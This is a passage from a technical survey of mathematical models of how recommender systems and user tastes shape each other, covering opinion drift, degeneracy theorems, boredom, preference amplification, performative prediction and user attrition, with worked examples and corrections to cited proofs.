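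Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, let the prejudice keep influencing the opinion when the user doesn't click, so the opinion becomes (α o₀ + β o(t))/(α + β). Combining this rule with Rossi and colleagues' click probabilities reverses the argument. An unbroken series of favourable articles takes the example user to about 0.61, compared with 0.65 if every article counts, and a series of unfavourable ones takes them to about −0.15 instead of −0.35. With random articles, the average opinion stays at 0.3 under either version of the click-only rule, because the user's preference for agreeable articles exactly offsets the pull towards the centre.

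Mollabagher and Naghizadeh's own users follow a plan instead of clicking at random. Time is divided into blocks, and in each block the user first clicks on everything, then on nothing. The theorems assume that the recommender shows the same item u in every round. A user who always clicks ends at the usual point between prejudice and item. A user who clicks for less time in each successive block eventually stops clicking, and their opinion returns to o₀. An adaptive user cuts back only if their opinion is too far from o₀ at the end of a block, and their drift at the start of each block eventually falls within the chosen tolerance.

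That guarantee limits drift only when the user checks their opinion, which can still change sides between checks. One of the paper's simulations has α = 0.25, β = 0.2, o₀ = −1, u = 1, blocks of eight rounds and a tolerance of 0.1. With these values, a user who always clicked would go from complete opposition to mild support, at 0.375. The adaptive user settles on two clicks per block. Those clicks take the opinion from about −1 to about +0.32, and six rounds without clicking bring it back to within about 0.01 of −1, so the user meets the tolerance at each check.

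*Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) places such users in a social network and proves that, under stated conditions, a user's probability of clicking almost surely falls to zero. Two later papers also start from the single-user loop. *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026) extends it to continuous time, several topics and many connected users. *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026) studies when a recommender designed by optimal control makes such a system unstable.

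### Individuals and the population

Lanzetti and colleagues apply the same user equation to a whole population and allow items anywhere on the line. Their first theorem covers the recommender from the earlier bell-curve example, which picks one random item for each user and shows it forever. Let h = α/(α + γ) be the weight that the initial opinion keeps in the long run. Each user's opinion converges to h times their initial opinion plus (1 − h) times their item, and the population's distribution converges accordingly.

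In that example, the final distribution is again a bell curve, but its standard deviation is σ√(h² + (1 − h)²), where σ is the initial standard deviation. The typical individual shift, measured as a root mean square, is √2 (1 − h)σ.

| Weight h of the initial opinion | Final spread of the population | Typical individual shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00σ | 1.41σ |
| 0.1 | 0.91σ | 1.27σ |
| 0.5 | 0.71σ | 0.71σ |
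| 0.9 | 0.91σ | 0.14σ |
| 1 | 1.00σ | 0 |

With some attachment, the distribution narrows, so individual movement is no longer completely hidden from a large enough survey. But the survey would not show how far people had moved. The rows for h = 0.1 and h = 0.9 have identical final distributions, although the typical person moves nine times as far when h = 0.1. Only a study that follows the same people over time could distinguish the two cases.

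The second theorem assumes a new random item in every round. The population's mean and variance again converge. The final distribution combines the initial opinions with noise that is close to a bell curve if memory is long, even if the items come from a very different distribution. For example, suppose initial opinions are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the weights are those of the first simulations, and each article is +1 or −1 by coin toss. The population's standard deviation then falls from 0.58 to 0.36, so a random mix of extreme articles makes the population more moderate. The theorem's bound on the distance from a bell curve is loose and shrinks so slowly that halving its value at β = 0.7 would require β to be about 0.9999.

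Neither theorem involves personalization, because the items are random and the recommender ignores the responses. Lanzetti and colleagues have only simulations for the recommender that keeps whichever item has received the best response. Each exploratory item either replaces the current one or doesn't, so the number of possible histories doubles with every exploration and soon becomes too large to analyse.

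They do prove that the probability of a replacement is the probability that a random item lies closer to the user's opinion than the current item does. It follows that if explorations are rare enough for opinions to settle in between, each replacement brings the item closer to an anchored user's initial opinion, and the user's opinion moves back with it. For example, a user with h = ½ who starts at 0 and sees an item at 0.8 settles at 0.4, which is 0.4 away from the item. A new item can replace the old one only if it lies between 0 and 0.8, and every such item is closer to the user's initial opinion than the old one. The same is true for any h strictly between 0 and 1.

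If exploratory items can fall anywhere near the user, the drift in this idealized case almost surely shrinks to zero. This may take a very long time, because the recommender compares each new item with the best response it has ever recorded, and that record becomes harder to beat. Without attachment, the drift does not shrink, because the user moves all the way to the first item and no other item can then be closer.

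This route back requires moderate items in the catalogue, and Rossi and colleagues' recommender has none. Davidson and Ye simulated many users who choose whether to like, dislike or ignore what they watch. In these simulations, offering neutral content effectively reduced polarization and radicalization when the catalogue held only a few positions.

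## When can interests grow without limit?

An anchored user's opinion always stays within the range set by its starting point and the items. Jiang and colleagues set no such range for a user's interest μ in an item, which is positive if the user likes the item and negative if not. In the version they simulate, interest rises by a fixed amount δ when the user clicks on the item and falls by δ when the user is shown it but doesn't click. Interest in one item does not affect interest in another, so we can study a single item shown repeatedly without modelling the recommender.

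They define two kinds of degeneracy. Write μ₀ for the initial interest, so that the drift for a single item is |μ(t) − μ₀|.

- Interest is weakly degenerate if lim sup |μ(t) − μ₀| = ∞ almost surely. Whatever distance you name, the drift exceeds it at some point, and exceeds it again however long you wait. In between, it may shrink back to nothing.
- Interest is strongly degenerate if lim |μ(t) − μ₀| = ∞ almost surely. For any distance you name, the drift eventually stays above it for good.

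### The linear case

Recall the linear rule μ(t+1) = (1 + k) μ(t) + b, which has no randomness. If k isn't zero, subtracting its fixed point, −b/k, from both sides gives

μ(t) + b/k = (1 + k)^t (μ₀ + b/k),

so every showing multiplies the distance from the fixed point by 1 + k.

| k | Interest under endless repetition |
|---|---|
| k > 0 | moves away from the fixed point exponentially |
| k = 0 | changes by b every time |
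| −1 ≤ k < 0 | settles at the fixed point without overshooting |
| −2 < k < −1 | settles, overshooting each time |
| k = −2 | alternates between two values forever |
| k < −2 | overshoots by more each time, without limit |

For example, the rule with k = −0.1 and b = 0.1 and the rule with k = 0.1 and b = −0.1 both have their fixed point at 1. One user starts just above it and another just below.

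| Showings | k = −0.1, start 1.2 | k = −0.1, start 0.8 | k = 0.1, start 1.2 | k = 0.1, start 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | 0.80 | 1.20 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 1.07 | 0.93 | 1.52 | 0.48 |
| 20 | 1.02 | 0.98 | 2.35 | −0.35 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 24.5 | −22.5 |

The user in the last column likes the item at first but comes to detest it. Jiang and colleagues give the limit for k > 0 as +∞, but this is true only for users who start above the fixed point. They also classify k < −2 as weak degeneracy, but it is strong by their own definition, because the distance from the starting value grows without limit even though interest keeps changing sign.

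### Two theorems about noisy users

With chance included, the rule becomes μ(t+1) = μ(t) + f(μ(t), ξ(t)), where the ξ(t) are independent random numbers and f can be almost any function. Let F(μ, x) be the probability that the next change is at most x when interest is at μ. Theorem 1 states that interest is weakly degenerate if F is continuous at (μ, 0) for every μ, and if there is some dividing level μ* such that

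- F(μ, 0) < 1 for all μ ≥ μ*, so interest at or above the level always has some chance of rising;
- F(μ, 0) > 0 for all μ ≤ μ*, so interest at or below the level always has some chance of falling.

For the proof, put the dividing level at zero and take any interval from −B to B. By continuity, there is a single ε > 0 such that, throughout the interval, interest rises by at least ε with probability at least ε from the upper half, and falls by at least ε with probability at least ε from the lower half. A run of about n = 1 + B/ε such moves takes interest out of the interval, and this run has probability at least εⁿ. The probability that interest is still inside after j blocks of n showings is therefore at most (1 − εⁿ)^j, which shrinks to zero as j grows. The same argument works for every B, so with probability 1 interest eventually leaves every bounded interval.

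The proof gives almost no information about timing. With B = 1 and ε = 0.1, it guarantees only a 10⁻¹¹ chance in every eleven showings.

Theorem 2 adds two conditions. No single showing may change interest by more than some constant c, and the average change f̄(μ) must be away from zero interest at both extremes, with f̄(μ) > ε when μ is large enough and f̄(μ) < −ε when μ is negative enough. Interest then goes to +∞ or −∞ almost surely, which is strong degeneracy.

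The proof splits the total change into a sum of average changes and a sum of surprises, where a surprise is the actual change minus its average. For a user far above zero, the average changes add up to at least εt after t showings. The surprises are bounded and have mean zero given the past, so their sum divided by t tends to zero, and the average changes eventually outweigh them. Azuma's inequality, which bounds the probability that such a sum strays far from zero, shows that a user who gets far enough out has a better than even chance of going to infinity. By Theorem 1, a user who comes back will get that far out again and face the same odds, so the chance of coming back ten times is below one in a thousand, and the chance of coming back infinitely many times is zero.

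The simulated user with δ = 0.01 clicks with probability 1/(1 + e^(−μ)). The average change in μ is positive whenever μ is positive and approaches 0.01 as μ grows, so Theorem 2 applies. By the standard formula for walks with steps of fixed size, a user who starts at 0.1 has about a 16% chance of ending at −∞, and one who starts at 0.3 has about a 0.1% chance. Early luck matters here too, but only for users who start close to neutral.

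The bound on step size is essential. Tudor (2025), in *A Transience Criterion for Uniformly Bounded Markov Chains*, repeats a classical example that can describe an interest that never goes negative. Each showing either triples the interest or resets it to zero, with equal probability, and from zero it jumps to a random positive level. A showing raises a positive interest by half on average, yet the interest always returns to zero.

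Escape does not require a constant outward push. In Tudor's examples with steps of one unit, the process escapes when its average change at level i is 1/(i + 1), but keeps returning when the average change is half that amount.

### A user who is weakly degenerate and keeps coming back

Consider a user whose interest follows

μ(t+1) = 0.9 μ(t) + z(t),

where z(t) is Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1. The change in one round is −0.1 μ(t) + z(t), so F(μ, 0) is the probability that z is at most 0.1μ. This probability varies continuously with μ and lies strictly between 0 and 1 everywhere. All the conditions of Theorem 1 hold, and the user's interest is weakly degenerate.

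This user's interest shows no runaway trend, though. Its expected value is 0.9^t μ₀, which tends to zero, and its distribution settles into a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation √(1/(1 − 0.81)) ≈ 2.3. Interest is beyond ±10 in about one round in 77,000 and beyond ±20 in about one in 3.5 × 10¹⁷, which at one item per second means once in eleven billion years. It eventually exceeds any limit only because Gaussian noise is unbounded and the process runs forever. After each excursion, expected interest moves 10% closer to zero every round.

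In their simulation, Jiang and colleagues draw δ for each item at random between −0.01 and 0.01, so for about half the items a click lowers interest and a showing without a click raises it. Theorem 2 doesn't apply to these items, because when δ is negative, interest moves back towards zero on average. The theorem therefore doesn't support their conclusion that interest in every item goes to ±∞. With δ = −0.01, the distribution of interest settles into roughly a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1. Theorem 1 does apply, but an interest that starts at zero would take more than 10²⁰ showings on average to reach 1 or −1.

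Weak degeneracy covers three cases that probability theory usually separates. *Rate of escape and central limit theorem for the supercritical Lamperti problem* (2009) describes them for a process on the positive half-line. If the average change points inwards, the process has a stationary distribution. If the average change is zero, the process behaves like a fair coin-toss walk, which always returns but has an infinite average return time. If the average change points outwards by at least a constant, the process escapes at a positive speed. Theorem 1 can hold in all three cases, so weak degeneracy is not evidence of lasting drift, but strong degeneracy is, because it rules out a return.

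### Interests with limits

Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022) argue in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* that unbounded interest in one type of content is an implausible prediction. They build models from known psychological effects and prove that preferences in these models stay bounded. One such effect is mere exposure, the tendency to like things more after seeing them often. Their model of this effect is the one-line user with vectors in place of numbers, so preferences never leave the region spanned by the starting point and the catalogue.

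An appendix to Jiang and colleagues' paper partly answers this objection. If interest lies in an open interval, such as the chance of a click between 0 and 1, an increasing function ψ can map the interval onto the whole number line, and the theorems then apply to ψ(μ). For a probability p, a natural choice is the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). The paper's simulation already relates interest to clicks this way, so an interest of 5 means a 99.3% chance of a click and an interest of 10 means 99.995%. Degeneracy then means approaching the boundary of the interval. A weakly degenerate user comes arbitrarily close to 0 or 1 again and again, and a strongly degenerate user eventually stays arbitrarily close.

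On a bounded scale, however, degeneracy no longer measures drift. Dean and Morgenstern's user who likes a repeated item converges to it, so their affinity approaches the upper limit of 1. If θ is the angle between user and item, −ln(tan θ) rises by ln(1 + η) with each showing, without limit. A user who starts 20° from the item is therefore strongly degenerate, although their tastes never move more than 20°. An anchored user whose opinion moves from 0.3 to 0.65 on a scale from −1 to 1 isn't degenerate, because 0.65 is well inside the scale. Degeneracy also depends on where the scale ends, since the one-line user converges to whatever item the recommender repeats and counts as degenerate only if that item is at the end of the scale.

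### Could a growing catalogue prevent it?

Theorem 2 is about an item that the recommender shows infinitely often, and a finite catalogue always contains one. If the recommender shows l items per round from a catalogue of m, the average item has been shown lT/m times after T rounds, so at least one item has been shown that many times or more. This number grows without limit as T grows, and because the catalogue is finite, some item must be shown infinitely often. In the worst case, interest in that item degenerates.

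Jiang and colleagues extend the argument to catalogues that grow more slowly than linearly in time. They claim that some item must still come up infinitely often, but this doesn't follow. Suppose the recommender shows the first item once, the second twice, the third three times and so on. No item returns after its turn, and the first n items take n(n + 1)/2 rounds, so the catalogue needs to grow only like the square root of time.

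The conclusion still holds, but for a different reason. For infinite catalogues, Jiang and colleagues measure degeneracy by the largest drift over all items. The nth item gets n showings, so if every showing adds 0.01 to interest, the largest drift is 0.01n, which grows without limit.

To keep interests from growing without limit in the worst case, the recommender has to cap the number of times it shows each item. If one showing changes the user's interest in an item by at most c, a cap of N showings limits the drift for that item to cN. But a recommender that shows l items per round then needs at least lT/N different items over T rounds, so the number it needs grows linearly with T. For example, if it shows five items per round and each item at most ten times, it needs a new item every two rounds for as long as the user stays.

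Linear growth makes the cap possible, but the recommender still has to impose it. In the simulations, a recommender that knew the user's interests and showed the five items that interested the user most caused degeneration even when five new items arrived every round.

Random selection doesn't guarantee against degeneration either. With 100 items at the start and five more each round, an original item has a 5/(100 + 5t) = 1/(20 + t) chance of being among the five shown in round t. These chances sum to infinity, so with independent draws every item is almost surely shown infinitely often, and Theorem 2 applies to every item with positive δ. But the sum grows only logarithmically, so after ten thousand rounds an original item has been shown about six times on average. Jiang and colleagues report that random selection stops degeneration in a growing catalogue, which is nearly true over any realistic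 period.

A practical difficulty is that an "item" in the model can be a category as well as a single piece of content. If a user's interest attaches to a topic, every new video on that topic counts as another showing of the same item. A platform could then add thousands of videos a day without slowing degeneration, because slowing it would require a steady supply of new topics.

### Boredom

Everyday experience suggests that repetition often makes people like things less. Models of this come mostly from research on bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only the reward of the one it picked. In the model of Liu, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2020), in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, each item has a satiation level s that follows

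s(t+1) = γ (s(t) + u(t)) + noise,

where u(t) is 1 if the recommender shows the item in round t and 0 if it doesn't, and γ is the share of satiation that carries over. The user's enjoyment is b − λs. With b = 3, λ = 3, γ = 0.5 and no noise, enjoyment over consecutive showings goes 3, 1.5, 0.75, 0.38, and approaches zero. Each round that the item rests, half of the lost enjoyment comes back.

Under constant repetition, this is the linear rule again, with 1 + k = γ. Since 0 ≤ γ < 1, we have −1 ≤ k < 0, so enjoyment always settles. With noise and γ = 0.9, it is the earlier mean-reverting process, centred on a lower level. Theorem 1 therefore implies that a user who is merely bored also has weakly degenerate interests.

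When showing an item raises a user's interest in it, a greedy recommender ends up showing only one item. For the opposite sign, Liu and colleagues prove that if all items have the same parameters and there is no noise, the greedy recommender shows them in rotation, and that no other sequence gives more total enjoyment. In the example, showing one item forever brings enjoyment down to 0, while rotating two items keeps it at 2 and rotating five keeps it at 2.9. If the items differ, the greedy recommender can do worse than one that plans ahead, because resting the favourite for longer sometimes increases total enjoyment.

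Clerici, Laforgue and Cesa-Bianchi (2023), in *Linear Bandits with Memory*, use one formula to model both growing and shrinking rewards. In a special case, the reward from an item after n earlier showings is proportional to (1 + n) raised to a fixed power. With a power of 0.5, the reward after 99 showings is ten times the original and keeps growing. With a power of −0.5, it is a tenth of the original and keeps shrinking towards zero. Growth without limit also requires unlimited memory. If only the last 99 rounds count, the reward with a power of 0.5 never exceeds ten times the original.

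But boredom doesn't always prevent degeneracy. *A single algorithm for both restless and rested rotting bandits* (2026) covers items whose reward never rises, either with more showings or with time. If interest in such an item falls by 0.1 at every showing (k = 0 and b = −0.1 in the linear rule), it goes to −∞ if the recommender keeps showing the item. A greedy recommender would switch to something else, but if every item in a finite catalogue behaves this way, interest in all of them falls without limit. In the linear rule, stability therefore depends on whether a user who has moved away from the fixed point moves back toward it or further away, which the sign of k determines, and not on whether a showing raises or lowers interest at the start.

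Some evidence supports the pull back. Khosravi, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023), in *Preferences Evolve And So Should Your Bandits*, model a user state that moves a fixed fraction of the way towards an end value set by each item. They base this on experiments by Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, who changed the mix of ads for randomly chosen users and tracked how often they clicked. The best-fitting curve for the change in click rate was α(1 − e^(−βt)), which levels off as the linear rule does when k is between −1 and 0. But these experiments measured people's willingness to click on ads in general, which may behave differently from a taste for one topic.

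Psychologists have found that exposure can raise or lower liking in the short run. Curmei and colleagues cite an experiment in which each extra exposure to a product's proportions raised its rating by 0.2 on a 7-point scale, and another in which enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points out of 100 between ten seconds and one minute in. The rise can't continue for long, since at 0.2 per exposure a rating would go from the bottom of the scale to the top in thirty exposures.

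The direction may also differ between people. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations* (which Dean, Dong and colleagues cite under the name Leqi), had 78 people rate the same 50 comics from five series on a 9-point scale. One group saw the series in rotation, and the other saw ten comics from one series before moving to the next. Among people who read comics less than daily, ratings were 0.6 to 1.5 points higher in the rotating group, depending on the series. Among daily readers, they were 0.4 to 0.7 points lower. Each comparison involved only about 20 people per group, and the daily readers' gap was similar for all five series, so a few generous raters in one group could account for part of it. If the difference is real, a recommender that repeats what people like would bore occasional readers and might strengthen the tastes of regular ones.

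## What happens when the recommender is retrained on tastes it has shaped?

The recommenders in the earlier models knew the user's tastes or kept simple counts of clicks. A commercial system instead fits a model to past behaviour and refits it as new data arrive, and its earlier recommendations have influenced those data. *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues, 2021) analyses this loop for matrix factorization, which learns the user and item vectors from past responses.

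### A user who stays ahead of the model

Each item has a fixed vector x, and the recommender keeps a vector u for the user. It scores an item as s = u·x and predicts that the user will like it with probability σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), so a score of 0 means 50%. It shows each item with probability proportional to e^(βs), so it explores widely when β is small and almost always shows the top-scoring item when β is large. After each response, it takes a gradient step, changing u slightly to make that response more probable under the model.

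The user actually likes an item with a positive score with probability

σ(s) + γ (1 − σ(s)) r(s), where r(s) = 2.33 s e^(−s²).

For negative scores, the mirror image of this formula applies, and the user likes the item less than predicted. The sensitivity γ lies between 0 and 1. The function r peaks at moderate scores and fades at extreme ones, on the assumption that people with firm opinions hardly change them. The drift can be substantial, though Kalimeris and colleagues describe it as slight. With γ = 0.5 and a score of 0.5, the model predicts a 62% chance of a like, but the true chance is 79%. After the recommender raises the score to match, the true chance exceeds the new prediction too.

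The main theorem assumes that the item vectors span every dimension, so that any change in u alters some score. Then u = 0 is the only fixed point, and from any other start u gets longer in every round. The proof is short. On average, a round adds to u a term c·s·x for each item, where c is positive. The squared length of u therefore grows by at least twice the sum of c·s² over all items, which is above zero unless every score is zero. This works for any β and any positive γ. At the fixed point the user likes everything with probability 50%, so only a completely indifferent user stays put. (In Bhagat, Kalyanaraman and colleagues (2021), in *When do recommender systems amplify user preferences?*, a summary for the general public, the claim is that no fixed point exists. One does exist, but it is unstable.)

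A longer u means stronger likes and dislikes, but not necessarily different ones. This theorem covers only the length of u, whereas Dean and Morgenstern fix the length and study the direction. The theorem also gives no rate of growth. For a catalogue of one item with x = 1, a starting score of 0.5, γ = 0.5 and a learning rate of 1, the score reaches 2 (an 88% predicted chance of a like) after about 50 rounds. It takes nearly 8,000 rounds to reach 3 (95%) and about 12 million to reach 4 (98%). The score has no upper limit, but almost all the noticeable change happens early.

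Kalimeris and colleagues also claim that every score moves away from zero if the item features are decorrelated, meaning that the matrices xxᵀ add up to the identity. The printed proof works only if there are exactly as many items as dimensions, and real catalogues have far more items. A counterexample uses three items in the plane, 120° apart and each of length √(2/3), which satisfies the condition. The vector u has length 1 and lies 85° from the first item and 35° from the second. With β = 1, γ = 0.5 and a learning rate of 1, the first item's score falls from 0.07 to below zero in four rounds, turning a mild liking into a mild dislike. This happens because the recommender mostly shows the second item, and the resulting updates pull u away from the first. The counterexample does not affect the result about the length of u.

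The theorem depends on the assumption that the user has no taste apart from the model's estimate. The formula contains only s, so if the recommender assigns the same vector to two people with opposite tastes, they behave identically from then on. A wrong first guess becomes the user's actual taste, which the loop then strengthens.

### Simulations and a trial at Facebook

The simulations use 15-dimensional vectors and four catalogues, which are two synthetic ones with 100,000 items each, one of 10,208 films and one of 982 songs. For films and songs, the starting vectors come from the ratings of the 50 most active users in each dataset. In every setting, u grew longer, and the average probability of a like moved towards 1 for items with positive scores and towards 0 for the rest. Recommendations also concentrated on the 5% of items closest to the initial u, faster when β was high. When the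 recommender learned from 30 randomly drawn items per round instead of from the average response, u still grew, but the concentration was weaker and varied a lot between runs. Even in the simulations with real data, the drift formula generates every response after the starting point, so they are not evidence that real people drift this way.

Other simulations looked at rare, problematic content, for users whose initial vector already pointed towards it. Cutting its share of the catalogue from 1% to 0.1% did not stop its share of recommendations from rising. Making the recommender learn more slowly weakened the amplification. In this model, though, slowing the recommender also slows the user, because the user's taste is defined by its distance from the recommender's prediction. If users' tastes changed independently of that prediction, in response to what they saw, a slow recommender might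 lag behind them.

Changing the learning rate wasn't feasible in Facebook's production system, so the team tried a simpler intervention. They selected users for whom borderline nudity (mild content that broke no rules) made up, on average, over 25% of the videos they saw in a week. For 37,000 of these users they multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1, and another 37,000 served as controls. Over three weeks the treated group saw progressively less of this content, and their likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%. The trial didn't measure tastes, but if anything, the rise in engagement suggests that these users had been getting more of this content than they wanted. That fits poorly with a model in which people come to like whatever the recommender predicts they like.

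### Fixed points of retraining

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a general theory of models that change the data they predict. Deploying a model with parameters θ produces a data distribution D(θ). The model is performatively stable if it has the lowest expected loss of any model on D(θ). Refitting it on that data returns the same model, so it is a fixed point of retraining.

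Whether repeated refitting reaches such a point depends on three constants:

- the sensitivity ε: changing the parameters by a distance of 1 moves the data distribution by at most ε, measured by the average distance that probability has to travel;
- the curvature m: as a function of the parameters, the loss curves upwards at least as steeply as a parabola with second derivative m;
- the smoothness L: the slope of the loss changes by at most L when the parameters or the data point change by 1.

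If ε < m/L, repeated refitting converges to a unique stable model. Moving the model by some distance moves the data by at most ε times that distance, and moving the data moves the best fit by at most L/m times as much. One refit therefore multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εL/m, which is less than 1, so convergence follows from Banach's fixed-point theorem. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) repeats the theorem and warns that there is no guarantee if any of the conditions fails.

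Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin, but the same numbers can describe a user who sees two kinds of item equally often. The model predicts that the user likes the first kind with probability ½ + θ and the second with probability ½ − θ. The true probabilities are ½ ± (μ + εθ), where μ is the user's original taste and εθ is the model's influence. Each refit replaces θ with μ + εθ. With μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.3, a model fitted before deployment has θ = 0.1, and the refits give 0.13, 0.139, 0.142 and so on, approaching μ/(1 − ε) = 0.143. A different model, with θ = μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.25, has the lowest squared error on the data it produces once deployed.

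| Model | Predicted chance of a like, first kind | Actual chance | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted before deployment | 60% | 63% | 0.2340 |
| Stable | 64.3% | 64.3% | 0.2296 |
| Best overall | 75% | 67.5% | 0.2250 |

The best of the three models has the least accurate probabilities. It performs best because its exaggerated prediction makes the user less ambivalent and therefore easier to predict. It also moves the user furthest from the original 60%.

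The stable model can also be far from the original tastes. Suppose the user gives numerical ratings with no upper limit, the original rating is 1, and the rating after deployment is 1 + 0.9θ. For squared error, m/L = 1, so the convergence condition holds. Repeated refitting converges to θ = 10, where the predictions are exact and the user rates the item ten times as highly as before. Contraction therefore limits drift only weakly, as in the example of the stubborn one-line user.

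Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, show that the stable model can even be the worst one. In one version of their example, the response to a model is z = 0.75θ and the loss is −θz + θ²/2. For a given z, the best choice is θ = z, so each refit multiplies θ by 0.75 and the model shrinks to zero, where the loss is also zero. But once the response is included, the loss is −0.25θ², so every other model does better, and the best one is as far from zero as the rules allow. If zero was the users' original taste, the stable model leaves them there, while the best model moves them as far as it can. In the rating example, the stable model moved the user a long way, so a stable model can come with no drift or a great deal of it.

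Kalimeris and colleagues remark that matrix factorization doesn't satisfy the theory's requirements. The one-item case shows why the loop runs away. If the recommender refitted completely each time instead of taking a single gradient step, it would multiply a small score by about 1 + 4.66γ, or 3.3 when γ = 0.5. This factor is above 1 for every positive γ because the user always changes more than the model did. In Perdomo and colleagues' example, the user changes by only 30% as much as the model.

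If the recommender in the rating example learned more slowly, moving only a tenth of the way to the new best fit each time, it would still end at 10, but later. For losses with too little curvature, Perdomo and colleagues suggest adding a quadratic penalty on large parameters. With a penalty of θ²/2 added to half the squared error, refitting ends at θ = 0.91 and the user's rating at 1.82. The recommender then underestimates the user's taste by half, but it moves that taste by 0.82 instead of 9.

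### When no single model is stable

If a user likes an item exactly when the model predicts that they won't, refitting on the latest data alternates between predicting 0 and predicting 1 forever, and no stable model exists. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) instead let the recommender pick at random from all the models it has trained so far. This mixture is stable if no single model would have a lower average loss on the data that the mixture produces. They prove that the mixture approaches stability if the models come from a no-regret algorithm, meaning one whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight. Gradient descent on convex losses is no-regret, and so is refitting on the whole history if the loss has enough curvature. For this user, refitting on the whole history gives predictions that approach ½.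 The proof assumes nothing about how people respond.

Farina and Perdomo conclude that ordinary training methods prevent runaway feedback loops. They mean that the operator loses the incentive to replace the model, which can happen even while tastes run away. Their rates for gradient descent require a bounded set of parameters, so for the one-item user from earlier, we restrict the score to between −3 and 3. Gradient descent pushes the score up to 3 and keeps it there, because the user's preference still exceeds the model's score and 3 is the best fit allowed. Eventually almost all the models in the mixture are close to 3, and the mixture is stable even though amplification has gone as far as the bounds permit.

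### Populations with memory

In Perdomo and colleagues' framework, the data distribution depends only on the model. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) lets it also depend on the previous distribution. A fixed point is then a distribution paired with a model, where the model is optimal for the distribution and leaves it unchanged. If ε bounds how strongly the model and the previous distribution each affect the new distribution, refitting converges when ε(1 + L/m) < 1.

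For squared error, this halves the permitted sensitivity from 1 to ½. In their example, the next outcome is 1 + ε × the previous outcome + ε × the prediction. With ε = 0.4, refitting settles at 5. With ε = 0.6, each change is 1.2 times the one before, so refitting never settles. Without the memory term (ε × the previous outcome), it would settle at 2.5. Waiting for the outcome to settle before each refit doesn't help, because each change is then 1.5 times the one before.

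Memory does not destabilize retraining in another of their examples, where the new distribution is a weighted average of the old one and the response to the current model. If the user from the table keeps 70% of the old taste each round, refitting still ends at 0.143, but the remaining distance shrinks by 21% per round instead of 70%. Refitting converges here even though the general condition fails (0.7 × 2 is above 1), so the condition is sufficient but not necessary. Whether memory destabilizes retraining depends on whether new influences add to old ones or partly replace them. Brown and colleagues admit that there is no clear way to check in practice that a population follows any fixed rule of this kind, let alone how sensitive it is.

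### When users leave instead of changing

The data can also change because the mix of people using the platform changes. *Evolutionary Prediction Games* (2025) treats this as a special case of populations with memory. In this case, each group's distribution is fixed, and only the groups' shares change, depending on how accurate the model is for each group.

In *Stay or Stray*, Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to popularity bias, the tendency of recommenders to serve mainstream users better than niche ones. Their model divides users into a popular class, which makes up a fraction p of users, and a niche class. Each class prefers its own kind of item, and these preferences are fixed. The recommender predicts a user's class from their features with a regularized least-squares fit. A correct prediction raises the rate at which that class visits, and a wrong one lowers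 it.

The recommender learns much faster than the visiting rates change, so the analysis treats it as always having the best fit to the current mix of visitors. That leaves two equations for the two visiting rates, each between 0 and 1. A rate rises if the recommender is right about that class more than half the time and falls if it is right less than half the time. Writing the popular class's rate first, the equilibria are:

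- (0, 0), where everyone has left. The system can't reach it from any other start, because both rates would have to fall together. The recommender would then be wrong about both classes more often than not, and reversing all its predictions would give a better fit.
- (1, 0) and (0, 1), where one class stays and the other leaves.
- (1, 1), where both stay, provided that the recommender is right about each class more than half the time when everyone visits.
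- In some cases, a point on the edge such as (1, x), where the recommender is right about the niche class exactly half the time.

The paper's introduction lists only the four corners, and its Lemma 3.2 lists only (0, 0) and the edge points, but the equations allow all of these points. The niche class's rate falls whenever p exceeds a threshold p*, which changes with the visiting rates. If the two classes' average feature vectors point in sufficiently different directions (a negative inner product, adjusted for the spread of the features), both classes stay regardless of p.

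One of the paper's examples shows that the early trend can be misleading. The two classes are equally large and both start with a visiting rate of 0.5. The threshold starts at 0.53, above p = 0.5, so both rates rise. But the recommender fits the popular class much better, so that class's rate rises faster and its members supply a growing share of the data. When the rates reach about 0.60 and 0.51, the threshold falls below 0.5 and the niche class starts to leave. Solving the equations with the popular class at full attendance gives an edge equilibrium at x ≈ 0.79. If the niche class's rate were above that, it would climb to 1 and everyone would stay. The same two groups with the same tastes can end in either outcome, depending on their history.

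In the example, the niche class makes half of all visits at the start and none at the end. An analyst who tracked the average taste of active users would see it move all the way to the mainstream, although nobody's taste had changed. This is the reverse of Lanzetti and colleagues' bell-curve population, in which everyone's taste changed and the average stayed the same. The analyst couldn't tell from retraining whether tastes had changed or users had left, because the final model is stable and fits the remaining users well.

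Shashidhar and colleagues also examined about 410 million interactions on a commercial music platform. They counted users as lost after 30 days without activity. Close to half of the users who listened mainly to niche music left, compared with about a quarter of those who listened mainly to popular music. The model, fitted to user vectors from these data, also predicted in simulation that niche users would leave, but the actual niche listeners may have left for other reasons. Still, departures on this scale would distort any measurement of taste. If niche listeners had made up 30% of these two groups at the start, they would make up only 22% of those remaining, even if no one's taste had changed.

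## When does a population split into two opposed camps?

Polarization is a property of a population, so it depends on how people's tastes move relative to one another. In the simplest case, recommendations are not personalized, so everyone sees the same content.

### One stream of messages for everybody

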